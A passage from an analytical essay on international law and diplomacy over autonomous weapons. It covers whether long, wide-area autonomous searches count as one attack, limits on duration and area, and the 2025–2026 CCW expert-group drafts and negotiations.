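| Desert, eight hours | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edge of the town, one hour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Whole flight | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The flight comfortably passes the commander's test if all of it counts as one attack, but the hour near the town fails by a factor of nine if it counts as a separate attack. A longer authorisation can therefore make an hour that would fail on its own look acceptable by averaging it with hours that would pass.

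### The argument that "attack" can stretch too far

Richard Moyes, of the British advocacy group Article 36, brought this problem to the Geneva talks in a 2016 paper. The group had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013.

Moyes starts from the premise that the law requires a person to make a judgement about each attack, using information about a particular place and time. An autonomous weapon lets one decision cover a longer period, a larger area and more strikes, on objects the commander has never seen. If armed forces call all of this one attack, they can still point to a person who made the required judgement, but that judgement relates less and less to any one strike. In the extreme case, a person who authorises a weapon to attack enemy vehicles anywhere in a country for a month makes no meaningful judgement about the individual strikes.

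The law sets no point at which a search becomes too long to count as one attack. If a two-hour search is one attack, it is hard to explain why another fifteen minutes would make it two, and the same is true of the fifteen minutes after that. The NGO Article 36 therefore proposed that states require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The user would need to understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, and limits on time and area would keep that understanding accurate.

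### The replies

One reply to Moyes is that he reads into the law a limit its drafters left out. States already treat some large operations as single attacks. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. Several allies made similar declarations. An artillery barrage can last for hours and hit many targets under one plan.

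This shows that an attack can be long, but a barrage is a weak comparison with an autonomous weapon, because people have usually picked the places where the shells will land. Article 51 of the protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The drafters were evidently worried about attacks that spread across an area, though they set no maximum size.

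A better reply is that commanders can take precautions through the settings they load before launch. They can exclude a town, narrow the target types, or end the search before the market opens. Article 57 requires such steps when feasible, however long the attack lasts. In the example, leaving out the hour near the town would prevent 82% of the expected deaths and lose 5% of the expected launchers. A commander who could program that boundary would have little excuse for not doing so, even if the whole flight counted as one attack.

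Precautions loaded in advance work well for permanent features such as towns, but badly for people who move. These precautions depend on what the commander knows at launch, and that information goes out of date during the flight, as it did for the Tomahawk. If a wedding party gathers in the desert in the sixth hour, the boundary around the town will not protect the guests. The duty to call off an attack is also of little use if nobody can contact the weapon.

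It may also be wrong to ask how long an attack lasts. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol records a general feeling among the negotiators that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers somebody. By that reasoning, each drone strike would be an attack, but the hours of searching would not. The ICRC's present view, that commanders must judge every strike a weapon might make, has much the same effect. A commander could not justify a strike in a town by averaging the risk to civilians there with the lower risk in the desert. The main difficulty would then be foresight, because nobody can judge a strike without some idea of what will be near the target.

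The need to foresee an attack's effects is a stronger argument for time and area limits than the meaning of the word "attack". Moyes has identified a real danger, but a government that rejects the definition of attack still has to explain how its commanders can foresee the effects of a nine-hour search. The ICRC's May 2021 position on autonomous weapons combined the two ideas. The ICRC asked for binding limits on duration, geographical scope and scale, partly so that people could exercise judgement over a specific attack. It also asked for limits on the types of target and the situations in which the weapons are used, and for human supervision with the ability to intervene. It wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

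### The limits in the December 2025 draft

From 2024 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its job was to agree "elements of an instrument", which might or might not become a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, included these measures:

- States should make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
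- They should limit operation to a "defined perimeter" and use the weapons only against military objects.
- They should make sure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- They should make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it has a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both.

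The draft set no numerical limits on duration or area. States would have to restrict them only as far as needed to anticipate and control the effects. All four measures used "should", but a separate paragraph prohibited outright the use of LAWS whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

The limit on the number of engagements caps how many mistaken attacks a weapon can make, which time and area limits do not. A drone with ten missiles that may attack only once can make at most one mistaken attack, however long it searches. A single-use munition can attack only once anyway, so if an army launched a hundred of them, the limit would have to apply to the whole operation to have any effect. The draft's phrase "the scale of the operation" could cover this.

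The draft was stricter on upgrades than Directive 3000.09, which does not list longer endurance as a reason for a new review. Under the draft, states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon finds and engages targets "or on their anticipated effects". A larger fuel tank could have such an impact. At the error rate used in the LOCAAS examples, searching 300 km² instead of 100 km² would raise the chance of at least one mistaken attack from 9.5% to 26% if there is no real target in the area. But the reviewers would check whether the longer search complied with IHL, and could approve it.

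### The final week

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, the ICRC criticised the July draft for dropping a restriction on targets that had appeared alongside the perimeter in the December draft. The ICRC describes this restriction as a limit to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The July draft also had four measures on human control, down from five in the December draft. The perimeter was probably dropped too, unless the drafters folded it into the clause on geographical scope.

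The ICRC asked states to restore the target restriction, and its reasoning applies directly to long searches. A tank remains a military objective all day, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is one only while they are aboard. The longer the search, the more time the bus has to drop them off and return to its ordinary route before the weapon strikes. Restricting the weapon to tanks and radars removes that risk without shortening the search, although it does not protect people who walk past the tank.

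On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair circulated a revised text. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript from the United Nations (2026), the chair had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations objected to "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal.

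Paragraphs 34 to 37, which included human control and the measures to secure it, went to an informal meeting that evening because delegations regarded them as a package. The chair said part of paragraph 37 was "in essence" the language of the group's 2023 report with some clarification added. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that report called for limits on target types, duration and geographical scope. The chair therefore seems to have kept these limits in Thursday's draft by relying on wording that every state had accepted three years earlier.

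The chair also used "material" throughout to describe a change large enough to matter, because "substantially" was ambiguous. The day before, Mexico had shared the concern of Belgium and others about "substantial", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The December draft had used "significant". Under any of the three words, a government can describe a 20% increase in search time as too small to count.

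Reactions on Thursday were mostly favourable. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but warned that further cuts would endanger the whole package. Russia described the draft as another step in the right direction but said some points needed fine-tuning. The United States said its remaining concern was whether the text stated the law correctly, and called this "a technical exercise".

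The changes that followed were substantive. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, with the cameras off and civil society observers outside, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, almost double the number in many other delegations. That afternoon, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) still reported that there might be no agreement.

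The group adopted the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus in the early hours of Saturday, but it counts as adopted on 4 September because the group had stopped the clock.

### What survived

According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope also narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. The group names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The *Washington Post* reports that the text also lost a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

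Neither list includes the limits on duration and area. Both lists were meant to record losses, so the omission is moderately good evidence that some version of these limits survived. In den Bosch later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the adopted elements specify how people exercise control and judgement, and include "relevant measures in this regard". But none of these accounts quotes the final clause on duration and area, so its exact wording and strength remain uncertain.

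The evidence is better for the limit on what the machine may change. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) not to preclude autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. So a clause on mission parameters was still in the text at that stage. It had apparently been paragraph 37(d) the day before, which suggests that the negotiators had removed or merged a paragraph ahead of it.

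| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What probably happened to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements | Some version survived; the number of engagements is the least certain | Chair's explanation on 3 September; not among the reported losses |
| Defined perimeter | Dropped or merged by July 2026 | One measure fewer in the July draft |
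| Military objects only | Dropped by July 2026 | ICRC's request to restore it |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system | Survived, possibly with "material" as the threshold | Turkey's statement before the adoption |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Legal reviews survived as paragraph 37; the part on modifications is uncertain | Turkey's statement |

Losing the words "predictable" and "reliable" may matter more for long searches than any change to the limits. A state that has to show its weapon is reliable needs evidence of a low rate of mistaken attacks in the area where the weapon will fly. Without that duty, a state can set a wide area and simply assert that it anticipates the effects. The ICRC had told delegations in August that the requirements of predictability and reliability, together with the ban on effects nobody can anticipate, put into practice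 the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

Some of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the US military's Directive 3000.09, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency that also draws on the *Washington Post*. The United States was therefore resisting, in an international text, some requirements that its armed forces already had to meet under the directive, which it was rewriting.

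### Which weapons the limits cover

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a lethal way without intervention by a human operator. Because the test is capability, a munition with an optional autonomous mode, like the Mini Harpy, should count even if its users always keep an operator in the loop. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the group considered but did not adopt definitions based on what a weapon was designed for.

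This avoids much of the uncertainty about whether anyone has switched the autonomous mode on. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that it may also be too broad. If a network of sensors and computers can feed targets to a weapon, parts of the network might count as components of an autonomous weapon merely because they could be used that way.

The definition also appears to exclude some weapons that attack a group of targets. The chair explained that a weapon does not fall within the definition merely because it attacks a "specific group of targets" that people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category does fall within it. The Pentagon's directive draws the same distinction, and both leave it unclear how to treat a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives. If the weapon falls outside the definition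 while it hunts for the scattered vehicles, the limits on duration and area will not apply to that search.

### What the main parties want

Russia thinks existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting in September, it told the United Nations that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, two armies could both comply even if one limited a search to ten minutes and the other to ten days.

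The United States has also opposed new binding rules. On Thursday of the final week it endorsed, at least in general terms, an approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Its public objections concerned how the text described the law. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has a legitimate reason to check whether a sentence presents a treaty duty as binding on all states. That reason does not obviously explain why it wanted to remove the words on reliability, since states can agree to build reliable weapons without settling what the law already requires.

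Turkey joined the consensus conditionally. It is not a party to the protocol either, and it said that every "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. It also said that human control does not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. The UK praised the report and wanted a new mandate within the CCW. China supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus.

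Austria wanted negotiations to start. It told the meeting that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing, and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 voting members of the convention, or 55% of its 128 members.

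The ICRC supported the draft as a starting point and urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. It wanted to restore the limit on targets. It also wanted to prohibit weapons triggered by the presence of people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk violating IHL. For example, a soldier who surrenders in the third hour of a search is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may not detect the surrender. Neither addition would set a numerical limit on duration or area, but the ICRC did ask states to keep the detailed measures on human control, which it regarded as practical guidance.

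### The November Review Conference

The convention's members met again in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. On the opening day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries looked set to oppose binding negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure comes from a campaign, but nobody seriously disputes that supporters were in the majority.

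The CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot decide anything. The fullest account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty. Supporters first proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of that proposal were in brackets. On Friday a "framework protocol" replaced it, though few delegates seemed to know what this was. That was then replaced by "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

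At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Løvold says Russia played the larger part in the last hours, and reports corridor talk that its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

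Even with "prohibitions and restrictions" removed, the group can still write limits on duration and area into the instrument. But no state has promised that the instrument will contain any, and any one of the 128 can block them. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in 1997, but the countries least willing to give up the weapon did not join, and the same would probably happen here.

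### Whether limits without numbers would stop gradual widening

If the December wording became binding law, a state would have to limit duration and area enough for its commanders to anticipate and control the effects. Because this limit depends on effects, it would widen as sensors and software improved. In the LOCAAS calculations, software that makes a tenth as many mistakes lets a munition search ten times the area at the same risk. A state could therefore allow 100 km² before such an upgrade and 1,000 km² after it, and comply with the same rule both times.

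People who think the law exists to limit harm can accept this, since the expected number of mistakes is the same. But it does not address Moyes's concern about how much one human decision covers. Before the upgrade, somebody had to make a judgement about each 100 km², and afterwards only about each 1,000 km². Supporters and opponents of fixed limits disagree partly about whether the expected number of mistakes or the area covered by each decision matters more. The argument for looking only at harm also needs a reliable figure for the rate of mistaken attacks, and the states that would have to supply it removed the requirement for reliability.

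The clause on mission parameters would not help prevent gradual widening, because it restrains the machine and not the commander. The software would be barred from extending a one-hour limit to two hours, but the commander could set a nine-hour limit instead. Turkey's reading makes this explicit, and Directive 3000.09 has the same arrangement.

A "defined perimeter" without a maximum size is also a loose restriction. A circle drawn 200 km around a launcher is well defined, yet it encloses about 126,000 km². The requirement would still help, because somebody would have to choose the perimeter before launch, and investigators could compare a strike with it if they could obtain a record. A weapon that attacked until it ran out of fuel, wherever it had drifted, would break the rule. Limits without numbers are therefore more useful against open-ended autonomy than against an increase in an attack's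 duration from one hour to two, and then to four.

Limits on duration and area also depend on each other. The Ukrainian quadcopters tested in 2024 had a set area to search, so a rule on area alone might have allowed their attack. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026) summarises León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument that the current proposals leave a gap in enforcement when a weapon operates without a human link, because it is then hard to hold anyone accountable.

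Existing law may sometimes become stricter as technology improves. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and a precaution that was impossible in 1994 may be feasible now. If a cheap satellite link lets an operator look at each target, a commander will find it harder to justify sending the weapon without one. So although better recognition software supports allowing a larger area, better communications support requiring more human checks. Jamming weakens the case for those checks, because a link that the enemy can cut may not count as feasible. Armies also have the most reason to want autonomous searches where links are likely to be jammed.

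Numerical limits would be firmer, but a single number for all autonomous weapons would be a bad rule. A warship's gun that defends against incoming missiles may have to stay switched on for days, over water where there are few people to hit by mistake. A one-hour limit would be far too short for that gun and still too long for a munition hunting vehicles in a city. Amended Protocol II avoids this problem because its figures apply to particular kinds of mine. Negotiators could likewise set figures for a narrow class of weapons, such as munitions that search over land for vehicles after losing contact with their operators.

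Even then, the time limit would have to be shorter than the attacks armies already want to carry out. A generous limit would restrict nobody, as with American air-dropped mines, and commanders might treat any duration within it as officially safe. A one-hour limit would immediately change how they use a munition that can fly for nine hours, so the states that build such munitions would probably refuse it in a body where each of them has a veto.
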